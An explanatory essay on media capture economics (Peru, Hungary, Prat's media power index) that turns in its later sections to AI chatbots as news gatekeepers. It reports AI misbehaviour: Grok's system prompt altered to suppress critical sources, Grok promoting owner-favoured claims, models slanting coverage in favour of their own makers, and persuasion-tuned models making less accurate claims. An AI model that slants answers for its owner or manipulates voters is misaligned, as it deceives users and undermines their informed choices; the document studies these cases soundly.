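# Media capture theory and AI systems as information gatekeepers

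## What media capture is and when a government can buy silence

Media capture is control by a government or a private interest over what news outlets report, gained through payment, favours, ownership or pressure and without formal censorship. The word "capture" comes from regulatory economics, where it describes agencies that end up serving the industries they supervise. Capture matters for elections because voters learn much of what they know about a government from information gatekeepers, the organisations or systems that decide which public information reaches people and in what form. Economists developed the theory for newspapers and television, but social platforms and AI chatbots now do some of the same gatekeeping. The theory relies mainly on two formal models. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (2006), the economists Besley and Prat worked out when a government can afford to silence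 a whole news industry. Prat later calculated an upper limit on how much any one owner could sway an election.

Under media capture, newspapers keep publishing and the constitution may guarantee a free press, whereas a censor bans stories or closes papers. Dragomir (2026), in *The Architecture of Media Capture*, observes that captured systems "maintain the formal appearance of pluralism", sometimes with hundreds of outlets. He identifies four means of control: a compliant media regulator, loyalists in charge of public broadcasting, state money (especially advertising) that goes to friendly outlets and is withheld from critical ones, and the purchase of outlets by owners who depend on the government. His definition requires that most or all of a country's news media belong to a government-business cartel. Economists use the term more loosely and may call a single newspaper captured.

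A newspaper can be slanted without being captured. Readers may like to see their opinions confirmed, and a publisher who wants their money will slant the news to suit them. Reporters also have their own politics. Besley and Prat note that adding independent outlets can worsen bias from either of these sources, which is the reverse of what they find for capture. The right remedy therefore depends on the cause of the bias, which is often hard to identify because a pro-government newspaper in a pro-government town looks much the same whether its readers or the government are paying for it.

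### Peru's price list

The best-documented case is Peru in the 1990s, under President Alberto Fujimori. The country had regular elections, opposition parties, courts and a free press. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service, bribed politicians, judges and people in the media, and kept signed contracts, receipts and videotapes of himself counting out the cash. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000. A politician usually took $5,000 to $20,000 a month and a senior judge $5,000 to $10,000, while Channel 4, the most watched television station, took $1.5 million a month. Television as a whole cost more than $3 million a month, and a majority in Congress cost less than $300,000. The judges cost perhaps $250,000 a month, but this is a guess because the records for them are incomplete.

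Montesinos paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month under a contract that let him review each day's news before it aired and barred the channel from broadcasting anything about candidates without his written approval. He paid the tabloid *El Tío* $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline and $5,000 for each full-page article. The state also became Peru's biggest advertiser.

McMillan and Zoido attribute the high price of television more to bargaining power than to the owners' wealth. The owners were richer than judges, but their stations were heavily in debt, which should have made them cheaper to bribe. To control Congress, Montesinos needed only a majority, so he bought 17 of the 69 opposition members, and if one asked too much he could turn to another. With television he needed every widely watched channel, because a single holdout could undo what he had paid the others for. He did not bribe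 Channel N, a cable station with tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 it repeatedly showed a tape of him paying a congressman to change sides. The other stations followed, and the regime collapsed.

### The price of silence

Besley and Prat turn the holdout problem into a small game between an incumbent, n news outlets and the voters.

1. The incumbent is good with probability γ and otherwise bad. A good one gives voters a benefit of 1 per term, a bad one gives them 0. Voters cannot tell which they have before they vote, because the results of a war or a building programme take years to show.
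2. If the incumbent is bad, then with probability q all the outlets obtain the same verifiable proof of it. If the incumbent is good, there is nothing to find. Outlets cannot invent news.
3. The incumbent knows what the outlets hold and makes each a private offer. An outlet that accepts keeps quiet, and one that refuses publishes.
4. Voters read whatever has appeared and choose between the incumbent and a challenger of unknown quality, who is also good with probability γ. One report anywhere is enough to inform all of them.

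Re-election is worth r to the incumbent. An outlet that publishes alone earns audience revenue a; if m outlets publish, they split it and earn a/m each. The incumbent must spend τ to deliver one unit of benefit to an outlet. This transaction cost represents legal risk, lost reputation and waste. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media, fairly low for a broadcaster whose owner has other businesses that a minister can help, and high for companies that have many shareholders or are foreign-owned.

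If the incumbent only had to compensate each outlet for the revenue it would lose by staying silent when all n would otherwise publish, each outlet's loss would be a/n. Compensation would then cost τa/n per outlet and τa in total, however many outlets there were. Plurality, the presence of many independently controlled sources, would then give no protection against capture.

To silence the press, the incumbent must pay every outlet as if it were the only one with the story. If the other outlets stay quiet, an owner who refuses the bribe has the story to himself and earns the full a, so he turns down anything less. Paying only some outlets wastes the bribes, because a single report informs everybody. The incumbent therefore pays either all n outlets or none. Paying them all costs τa each, or nτa in total, which is worth it when nτa is less than r, that is, when n < r/(τa).

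If r = 100, a = 10 and τ = 2, each outlet costs 20 to silence. Silencing four outlets costs 80, which leaves the incumbent 20 better off than losing office, and voters hear nothing. A fifth outlet raises the total to 100, which is all that re-election is worth to her. She is then indifferent, and the model assumes that she does not pay. Compensating owners only for lost revenue would have cost 20 in total in both cases, so the fifth outlet prevents capture only because owners can hold out for more.

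When the incumbent has bought the press, voters see no bad news whether she is good or bad, so they learn nothing and keep her. Turnover is zero and voters' expected benefit is γ in each term. With a free press, a bad incumbent loses office with probability q, so turnover is q(1 − γ) and the expected benefit in the second term rises to γ + q(1 − γ)γ. If half of all politicians are good (γ = 0.5) and the press finds proof four times in five (q = 0.8), the chance of a change in office is 40 per cent and the second-term benefit is 0.7 instead of 0.5. Because q does not appear in the capture condition, better investigative reporting does not help voters in this version of the model if their government can afford to suppress the results.

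Besley and Prat also let outlets enter the market at a fixed cost c. A free market then supports about qa/c outlets, and the government captures the industry when that number is below r/(τa). Scarce broadcasting licences and limits on foreign ownership therefore help a government that wants to buy silence. In another extension, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting. The incumbent then needs to buy off only the best-informed ones, and the prospect of a bribe gives outlets another reason to hire good reporters.

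A government that cannot pay outlets can offer them access instead, such as an interview with the prime minister. This works only if an interview that every outlet gets is still worth more to each of them than being the only one to publish the scandal, so having many outlets makes capture harder here too. When the incumbent can choose how much to steal, scandals become a less reliable sign of an independent press, because a vigilant press deters theft as well as exposing it. A country without scandals may therefore have a very independent press or a very servile one.

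### When more outlets make silence cheaper

The protection that plurality gives depends on audience revenue, a, staying constant as n grows. Suppose a falls from 10 to 5 in the worked example, as it might if advertisers moved elsewhere. Silence now costs 10 per outlet, so the five outlets that were safe cost 50 to silence, and it takes ten to make the total more than the government can pay. If the new outlets themselves cause the fall, they increase the number of outlets the government must pay but reduce the payment to each. Going from four outlets to eight while a halves leaves the total at 80. If a falls by more than half, the eight outlets cost less to silence than the four did.

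*The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) models this worry by keeping the same game but dropping the assumption that one report informs everyone. A share α of voters looks for political news wherever it appears; the rest pick one outlet for the sport or gossip and learn only the political news it prints. If the seekers are a minority, the incumbent can leave a few outlets free and still win, because she needs only half the electorate to stay uninformed. The free outlets also lower the bribe that other owners will accept, because an owner who refuses no longer has the story to himself and must share the seekers with the outlets already publishing it.

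The second change concerns money. Profit in their model is readership raised to a power δ, and they are mostly interested in δ above 1, where profit grows faster than readership. They derive this case from a market in which outlets sell space to one large advertiser. One of their simulations sets α = 0.4, δ = 2 and the value of re-election at 1. Their formula then gives these prices:

| Outlets in the market | Outlets to silence | Total price | Does the incumbent pay? |
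|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.96 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 1.12 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 1.28 | no |
| 6 | 5 | 0.40 | yes |
| 12 | 10 | 0.31 | yes |

The price of buying silence rises with the number of outlets up to five, as Besley and Prat would predict, but falls sharply at six. With six outlets, the incumbent can leave one unbribed, because it informs only the 40 per cent of voters who seek out news and a sixth of everybody else. Together they make up exactly half the electorate, and a tie keeps her in office. The price goes to zero as the number of outlets grows without limit.

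How far this overturns the older result depends on the electorate and on the business. If at least half of voters seek out political news, the incumbent must again silence every outlet, and the older result holds. If profit rises only in proportion to readership, the price of silence does not fall to zero. Peru provides some support for both results. Montesinos dismissed the daily *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, and its criticism did not bring him down. Yet *El Comercio* also owned Channel N, which had a small audience but broadcast the story that brought him down once the big stations repeated it.

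Some evidence supports the separate links in the chain. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite work by Julia Cagé, who found that the entry of a new newspaper cut the circulation of existing ones by nearly 20 per cent and their revenues by about 40 per cent. They also point to Bulgaria, where most traditional media lose money, public institutions are the largest advertisers and every government gets favourable coverage. These examples illustrate the links but don't test them. Another 2020 version of Trombetta and Rossignoli's paper comes closer to a test, with an event study of Europe's switch to digital television, which made room for more channels. The study finds that the media became less free from political influence. The December 2020 version omits that study, so it is probably wise not to rely on its result.

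### Evidence from newspapers and television

The broadest but crudest evidence comes from Besley and Prat's comparison of 88 countries by who owned their five largest newspapers. Where the state held more than 30 per cent of that market, the head of government had been in office for 12.44 years on average, against 5.23 elsewhere, a gap of 7.21 years. Where the top five papers had more than three quarters of the market, heads of government had been in office 5.46 years longer than elsewhere. Corruption was higher in both groups, by a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 6. These results fit the model, with state ownership standing in for a low τ and concentration for a low n. They fit other explanations equally well, such as that long-serving rulers have had more time to take over newspapers, and Besley and Prat say plainly that the figures do not establish causes.

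Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2010 that audiences shape the slant of American newspapers and that the owner's identity has no significant effect. This is evidence against explaining every slanted paper by its owner. It is weaker evidence against the capture model, because the model predicts little capture where commercial revenue is large and favours are hard to deliver.

Italy is an intermediate case. Silvio Berlusconi owned the three main private television stations while he was prime minister, but Trombetta and Rossignoli point out that he never controlled the whole television industry. They cite Ruben Durante and Brian Knight, who found in 2012 that viewers partly changed their habits in response. The basic model does not allow for viewers protecting themselves by switching channels, because it assumes that either everyone learns the news or no one does. The Italian result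 suggests that switching works for some viewers, while many others are no better off.

The most convincing study of the mechanism, *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017), compares advertising by Hungarian state-owned firms between 1994 and 2016 with advertising by private firms, which serves as the benchmark for what the market would have done. The investor Lajos Simicska, a college roommate of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, owned much of the pro-government press through his group. In 2011 the group bought the free daily *Metropol*. Within a month, state-owned firms raised the paper's share of their print advertising from 20 to 50 per cent, while private firms made no similar change. In February 2015 Simicska and Orbán fell out in public, and the share going to Simicska's two dailies dropped from 60 to 20 per cent.

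Coverage also changed. After the quarrel, Simicska's main political daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, ran markedly more articles on government corruption. When a business group linked to an Orbán ally bought the news site Origo in 2016, Origo's coverage of corruption fell relative to a similar site's.

Readers' tastes do not change in a month, so the timing lets Szeidl and Szucs rule out most market explanations. Shared ideology is harder to exclude, although it cannot easily explain why state firms also advertised heavily on Simicska's billboards, which carry no articles. In the published version, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) conclude that both the owners' beliefs and the exchange of favours drove coverage, so the government would have got some of the silence for free. The 2017 draft puts the transaction cost close to the τ of 2 in the worked example, estimating that the Hungarian government spent about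 $1.90 to deliver a dollar of benefit through advertising. The study does not measure the effect on votes.

Hungary's April 2026 election fits poorly with the basic model, in which a captured press means no political turnover at all. Orbán's party, Fidesz, controlled about 80 per cent of the media market, and up to 90 per cent of state advertising revenue went to outlets that supported it, according to the Associated Press report *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (Spike, 2026). Orbán still lost, and the opposition party Tisza took nearly 70 per cent of the seats in parliament, according to Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026).

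Part of the answer is that the capture was incomplete. Independent outlets survived, and market share is not the same as share of voters' attention, which Prat's later index uses. Another part may be that voters could feel the results of policy before they voted, which the theory assumes they cannot. In *Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026), an interview published by Lakmusz, a Hungarian site that covers disinformation, the media researcher Ágnes Urbán pointed to a forecast based on economic data that had come close to the result, and granted that people like herself may have overrated propaganda. The social psychologist Péter Krekó gave propaganda more weight. He argued that similar campaigns had worked in 2022 and stopped working after a scandal over a presidential pardon destroyed the government's credibility. One election is too little evidence to choose between these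 explanations, though both researchers thought it mattered that Meta and Google had stopped carrying political advertising, which Fidesz had bought in huge quantities.

The aftermath fits the theory better. Spike reports that scores of Fidesz-tied outlets and influencers cut back sharply or closed once the state advertising stopped. They had little audience revenue to fall back on. Urbán had expected this in May, when she told Lakmusz that after years of receiving billions in state money, these companies no longer knew what their audience needed.

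## How much influence one news source could have on an election

In Besley and Prat's model, one honest report is enough to inform every voter. But real voters hear mostly what their own sources tell them, so a single owner may be able to sway an election even while the rest of the press reports freely. In *Media Power*, Prat (2018) defines an owner's power as the ability to make voters choose candidates they would have rejected under unbiased reporting, and derives an upper limit on it. The calculation is the same whether the owner has political aims or is returning a government's favours.

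### Why market shares mislead

Regulators usually measure concentration one platform at a time, and by that standard American news looks competitive. The Herfindahl index, which adds up the squared market shares of an industry's firms, was 545 for radio, 253 for television and 191 for daily newspapers in figures from 2009. The Department of Justice treats anything below 1,500 as unconcentrated. But the index doesn't measure whether a station's viewers also read a newspaper or get all their news from that station.

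Prat's essay *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates the problem with an imaginary country of 20 million citizens and two television channels. Ten million citizens watch only TV1. Five million divide their time equally between TV2 and a newspaper. The other five million divide theirs equally among TV2, a second newspaper and two websites. Each channel therefore has 10 million viewers and half the television market.

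The two channels differ in attention share, s, which is the fraction of a voter's news attention that goes to one owner's sources, averaged over all voters. TV1 has all the attention of half the population, so its share is 50 per cent. TV2 has half the attention of one quarter of the population and a quarter of the attention of another quarter, so its share is 18.75 per cent. The last column below gives the power index for each source, using the formula derived in the next part.

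| Source | Audience | Attention share (s) | Power index (Π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV1 | 10 million | 50% | 1.00 |
| TV2 | 10 million | 18.75% | 0.23 |
| First newspaper | 5 million | 12.5% | 0.14 |
| Second newspaper and each website | 5 million | 6.25% | 0.07 |

In 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission tried to combine platforms into a single measure, the Diversity Index, but it gave equal weight to all outlets on the same platform in a city. In New York, *The New York Times* would have had the same weight as the *Staten Island Advance*. An appeals court struck the index down. Prat avoids choosing such weights by starting from a survey of what each person reads and watches.

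### From attention to votes

Let σ, a number between 0 and 1, be the quality of the better of two candidates, and let 1 − σ be the quality of the worse one. The candidates are equally good when σ = 0.5. The simplest version of the index follows in four steps.

1. Outlets receive a large number of news items, of which a fraction σ favours the better candidate. Each voter remembers one item at random and votes for the candidate it favours. If all outlets report honestly, the better candidate gets a vote share of σ and wins.
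2. An owner with attention share s wants the worse candidate to win. He invents nothing, but publishes only the items that favour his candidate.
3. A voter now remembers an item favouring the better candidate only if it came from another outlet, which has probability 1 − s, and also favours her, which has probability σ. Her vote share falls to (1 − s)σ, and the worse candidate's rises to 1 − (1 − s)σ.
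4. The owner succeeds as long as that share is at least one half. Setting it equal to one half gives σ = 1/(2(1 − s)). The gap in quality between the candidates is σ − (1 − σ), or 2σ − 1, which at this point equals s/(1 − s).

The media power index is therefore Π = min(1, s/(1 − s)). An owner with a fifth of all attention has an index of 0.25, which is enough to produce a tie in a race that would have ended 62.5 to 37.5 under honest reporting. With half of all attention, the index reaches its maximum of 1, and the owner can get any candidate elected.

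The formula depends on every voter remembering only one news item. Remembering more makes some voters harder for the owner to mislead and others easier. Suppose σ is 0.6. A voter who never uses the owner's outlets and remembers everything will see that most news favours the better candidate and vote for her, whereas a voter who remembers one item will choose the worse candidate 40 per cent of the time. If a voter gets a third of her news from the owner, only 40 per cent of the items she sees favour the better candidate (two thirds of 0.6), so she is certain to vote for the worse one if she remembers everything. She would have a 40 per cent chance of voting for the better candidate if she remembered only one item.

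Prat's worst case assumes that each group of voters remembers whatever number of items helps the owner most, which is always either one or unlimited. The working paper, *Media Power* (Prat, 2015), applies both versions to daily news sources in the United States, using a 2012 telephone survey of about 3,000 people.

| Owner in 2012 | Main news sources | Π, one item remembered | Π, worst case over memory |
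|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | Fox News, *Wall Street Journal* | 0.221 | 0.419 |
| Comcast | NBC, MSNBC | 0.153 | 0.333 |
| Time Warner | CNN, Comedy Central | 0.120 | 0.286 |

On the simpler measure, News Corp could have turned a 61–39 defeat into a tie, and few American presidential elections have had a wider margin. A later article by Prat and a co-author gives Time Warner a value of 0.09 for the same year, the same as the working paper's value for CNN alone. The ranking of owners is probably more reliable than the absolute values, because it hardly changes between the two versions of the index or when Prat counts only independent voters.

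These are upper limits. Prat writes in *Can we measure media power?* that the index measures potential rather than actual influence, and he makes every doubtful assumption in the owner's favour. He assumes that the owner cares only about the election and will sacrifice profit and reputation to win it. He also assumes that the audience neither corrects for the bias nor leaves, although some of Berlusconi's viewers did leave, that no other outlet pushes in the opposite direction, and that voters cannot tell how many items the owner has left out. If voters knew what the owner was doing and ignored him, he would have no power unless he owned every source.

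Kurczy (2018), in *Who Controls the Votes?*, recalls that when Donald Trump was 11 points behind in the polls in 2016, Prat said Trump could still win because Fox News could swing about 12 points. Trump did win, but Prat's index is equally compatible with Fox having moved no votes.

### How many voters are naive

A more realistic index needs an estimate of the naive share, v, the fraction of voters who do not correct for a source's bias. If all other voters correct for it, the owner gains influence only from the naive part of his attention share, s, and the index becomes Π = vs/(1 − vs). Researchers who have an attention share and a measured effect on votes can also solve the formula for v.

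Prat calculates v for Fox News, whose attention share in 2012 was 0.163. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan had found in 2007 that the channel's arrival on local cable systems raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. A gain of 0.7 points for one party shifts the margin between two parties by 1.4 points, so Π is 0.014 and v is about 8.5 per cent. This gives News Corp as a whole an index of just under 0.016. Based on how close presidential elections have been over 50 years, Prat estimates that News Corp has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being able to swing one.

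The economists Martin and Yurukoglu reached a very different answer in another study of the same channel. They used channel numbers on the cable dial, because people watch a channel more when its number is low and the number has nothing to do with their politics. In a draft, they estimated that four extra minutes of Fox News a week made a viewer 0.9 points more likely to vote Republican. Prat concludes from this that over 80 per cent of voters are naive. But the working paper gives two values of the index for Fox, 0.087 and 0.154. The smaller value implies about 49 per cent, so only the larger fits his conclusion.

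The published article by Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) lowers the estimate to 0.3 points for 2.5 extra minutes. But it also contains a fuller model, in which the Republican vote in 2008 would have been 6.34 points lower without Fox, according to Kurczy. Putting these results into Prat's formula, with the 2012 attention share throughout, gives the middle rows of this table:

| Evidence on Fox News | Π | Implied naive share (v) |
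|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Kaplan: arrival on cable | 0.014 | 8.5% |
| Martin and Yurukoglu, published: extra minutes | 0.045 | 26% |
| Martin and Yurukoglu, draft: extra minutes | 0.087 | 49% |
| Martin and Yurukoglu, published: total effect in 2008 | 0.127 | 69% |
| Prat's higher value from the draft | 0.154 | 82% |

A study of American partisan newspapers opening and closing between 1869 and 2004 found no effect on party vote shares, so a newspaper's influence on an election may be zero. This suggests that v reflects how one audience responded to one source more than it reflects a fixed trait of the electorate, and a value taken from cable television may be a poor guide to other sources or audiences.

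### Thirty-six countries

Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?*, calculated the index for 36 countries from an online survey of more than 72,000 people in early 2017. On average, a country's leading organisation had about 12 per cent of attention. If a quarter of voters were naive, every country would have at least one organisation able to move 1 per cent of the vote. Television dominated the rankings. Of the 88 organisations that ranked in the top three in at least one country, 72 were mainly broadcasters and only four were mainly internet companies.

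Facebook was one of those four, and it made the top three in 14 countries. In the United States it came second to News Corp, with an index of 0.06 against 0.12. More Americans got news from Facebook (52 per cent) than from News Corp (46 per cent), but Facebook's users had more sources, so its attention share was only slightly more than half of News Corp's. A source's influence depends heavily on people who have few other sources, and Kennedy and Prat found that these people were more often poorer and less educated.

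The index depends heavily on the survey method. The BBC's index was 0.34 in the online survey and 0.65 when Kennedy and Prat used face-to-face interviews from 2016. News Corp's index fell from 0.22 in 2012 to 0.12 in 2017, but the first survey asked by telephone about regular use and the second asked online about the previous week, so the company did not necessarily lose about half its power. Neither survey recorded how long people spent with each source, so someone who glanced at a headline on Facebook and then watched an hour of television counted as giving equal attention to both.

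### How much attention chatbots get

The ranking of platforms had changed by 2026, when 54 per cent of people across 48 markets used social media and video networks for news, 52 per cent used television and 51 per cent used news organisations' own sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Adding AI chatbots raised the social and video figure only to 56 per cent, so most people who got news from a chatbot were already getting it from those networks.

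The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source. Use was highest among the young (17 per cent, against 5 per cent in the oldest group) and among the heaviest consumers of news. Chatbot users therefore tended to have plenty of other sources, as Facebook users did in 2017. Growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette (2026) reports no increase in Britain or the United States.

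Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, based on an August 2025 survey, found that 9 per cent of American adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75 per cent never did. Overall chatbot use is much higher. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey published in June 2026, which found that about half of adults used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information.

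*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll in which 15 per cent of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information before the November 2026 midterm elections. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 per cent of adults said in April that they never used chatbots to learn about politics, so a large minority did so at least occasionally. People may not think of much of what they ask before an election, such as how to register or who is on the ballot, as news.

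These numbers allow a rough estimate of the index. People in Kennedy and Prat's survey used 7.4 news sources on average. If 10 per cent of voters use a chatbot as one of 7.4 equal sources, all chatbots together have an attention share of about 1.4 per cent. Even if one company owned them all and every voter were naive, Π would be about 0.014, the same as the lowest estimate for Fox News. This estimate leaves out the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, which reach many people who would not say they use a chatbot.

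### A hypothetical chatbot with a quarter of all attention

Suppose that half of all voters divide their attention equally between one television channel and one chatbot, and the other half use neither. This hypothetical case goes far beyond anything the surveys show. The chatbot's attention share is 0.25 and its index is 0.33, enough to turn a 67–33 race into a tie. If only 8.5 per cent of voters are naive, the index drops to about 0.02 and the chatbot can overturn a lead no wider than 51–49. If 80 per cent are naive, the index is 0.25.

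How much voters remember makes an even larger difference. If the chatbot's users remember everything they are told, most of it favours the worse candidate, because half comes from the chatbot and the honest channel also reports some news in his favour. He wins all of these users' votes, which make up half the electorate, and needs only a few mistaken votes from the rest. The chatbot's index is therefore 1 in Prat's worst case.

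These calculations treat the chatbot as a separate source, but a chatbot often summarises what other outlets have published. If it only relays the channel's stories, the channel has 50 per cent of attention instead of 25, its index rises from 0.33 to 1, and the chatbot has no power. Prat counted aggregators such as Google News as independent sources, arguing that a company free to change its selection algorithm can bias the news as effectively as an editor. Prat acknowledged that this might overstate the power of new media and understate that of the original publishers.

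A chatbot complicates the choice because it rewrites stories as well as selecting them. The publisher can slant the story and the AI provider can slant the summary, so both may have power over the same minute of a voter's attention. Attention shares cannot represent this shared power because they must add up to one. A reasonable solution is to calculate the index twice, once crediting the publisher with the attention and once crediting the AI provider, and accept that the two sets of results overlap.

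Readers can limit the provider's power by checking the original source. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4 per cent of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot, compared with 19 per cent from search engines. The gap exists mostly because only about 9 per cent of people in those markets used chatbots for news. Nearly half of those users said they clicked through regularly. They were also more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked through to verify the news. But a third of them asked chatbots to judge how reliable a news source was, which gives the provider some influence over attention that the index credits to other sources.

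### What persuasion experiments reveal about naivety

No one has measured v for a chatbot in a real election. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that measure people's opinions before and after they talk to a model. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shift among opposing voters was about 10 points.

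In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive models gave many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to make those claims less accurate.

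These shifts can't be converted directly into a naive share, because an average of 3.9 points could mean a few people changed their minds completely or nearly everyone moved slightly. The AI models also argued openly for one side, whereas the owner in Prat's model hides his bias by leaving things out. People may be warier of an advocate than of a source that appears neutral.

An experiment with warnings comes closer to what v is meant to capture. DiGiuseppe and Robison, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. Some first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party, and this reduced its persuasiveness by 28 per cent. The warning made people correct for bias only in part, since most of the effect remained. Because ChatGPT was arguing against a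 misconception, the warning also made people discount accurate information.

Effects can be larger in an experiment than in an election campaign. Participants are paid to finish a political conversation that many would never have started, and researchers usually record their opinions straight afterwards, before the effect fades or the other side replies. Participants who change their answers on a rating scale may still vote the same way. But repeated use over months could make the real effect larger, which an experiment with a single conversation cannot measure.

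The effect is also limited by how many voters use the source. Suppose the 15 per cent of voters who planned to consult chatbots in 2026 had all used the same slanted one, and each had become 3.9 percentage points more likely to vote for its candidate. The candidate would have gained about 0.6 points, close to DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate for the arrival of Fox News. Even this overestimates the gain, because the 3.9 points applied only to voters who initially favoured the other side.

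## How the answers of AI systems can be steered, and by whom

A chatbot's answer about public affairs depends on decisions made long before anyone asks the question, some of them by people outside the company that runs it. Marc Faddoul, director of the research organisation AI Forensics, sorts these decisions into five layers in an article for the Taipei Times: the choice of training data; post-training, in which people or other AI models rate answers and the company adjusts the model towards the higher-rated ones; web search; the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions; and filters that check questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user.

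| Layer | Who can act | What changes in the answer | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider; anyone who publishes text in bulk | The facts and phrases the model has learned | Ask the same question in several languages; test whether the model can finish distinctive phrases |
| Post-training | The provider; a government that sets rules for it | Tone, opinions, habitual refusals | Put identical questions to many companies' models |
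| Web search | The provider; owners of the sites it finds | The sources behind the answer | Record the sources; repeat the question with search off |
| System prompt | The provider, or one employee with access | Anything from one topic to the general tone, overnight | Read the prompt if it is public; repeat questions daily and look for jumps |
| Filters | The provider; a government that requires them | Refusals and missing passages | Compare sensitive with harmless questions, and the app with the developer interface |

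Some layers take far more resources to change than others. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position* that filtering the training data and retraining takes enormous computing power but has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat a fact missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. Post-training takes fewer resources and its effects last, although determined users can sometimes get round them. Editing a system prompt takes almost no resources and is just as easy to reverse. A government or owner in a hurry to bury a scandal would therefore probably use the prompt or the filters.

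A slanted answer may come from someone's decision, a mistake, or the model's training text, and readers can rarely tell which from the answer alone. The cause may also matter for voters. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that models instructed to argue one side moved people's attitudes by over 10 points more than the same models did without that instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect.

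### Owners

Most of the documented incidents involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, according to Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), xAI's head of engineering said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to block answers based on sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May of that year, Grok began to bring up unsupported claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which Musk had also promoted. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. Faddoul doubts this because Grok's faults all seem to lean towards Musk's views, and Ball and Hackemann describe the episode as deliberate realignment. Both accounts attribute the change to a person, but they differ over whether Musk wanted it, which can't be determined from the edit alone.

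In another episode from 2025, Grok looked up Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, possibly without being instructed to. Finke and Casper later gave a newer Grok model a blog post about the episode and asked how a reader should change their dealings with xAI. The model replied "No changes needed" and counted xAI's quick response in the company's favour.

One answer like that proves little, so Finke and Casper ran a large test, registering the hypotheses and method in advance. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them in response to 25 differently worded requests. Other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness. The graders were not told which company's model had written each answer.

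Some models are more favourable to every company, and some scandals are worse than others, so the analysis removes the average leniency of each model and grader, the average severity of each story, and the effect of each wording. The remainder, which Finke and Casper call partiality, is the extra favour that a company's models give to stories about that company. Partiality would be 1 if a model were wholly favourable about its maker and wholly unfavourable about every other company, and 0 if it treated them all alike.

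Partiality was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic, 0.036 for OpenAI, and indistinguishable from zero for Alibaba, Meta and Google. xAI's figure amounts to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale and OpenAI's to about 0.14, too little for a user to notice in one conversation.

At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. That could be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models contained suspicions of this kind, mostly that a story about Anthropic might be made up. The sample also contains few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

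The study measures the slant but does not identify its cause. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or it might have produced the slant by accident, for instance by training on its employees' internal writing. The slant might also arise without any such training, because a model can identify its developer. Finke and Casper find a hint of intent in Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, in which the company asks Claude to be careful about reputational harm to Anthropic. But the passage concerns harm caused by Claude's own actions, so it is weak evidence of an instruction to play down bad news. The study found no measurable partiality for three of the companies, which suggests that the slant is avoidable, whatever its cause.

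A test shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections found a much larger gap, this time between parties. Convovo, a research studio led by a Cornell professor, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4 per cent of the time and Grok chose the Republican 91.7 per cent of the time, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026).

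Much of Grok's lean seems to have come from web search. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide turned up in 39 per cent of Grok's answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, search may not explain the whole difference.

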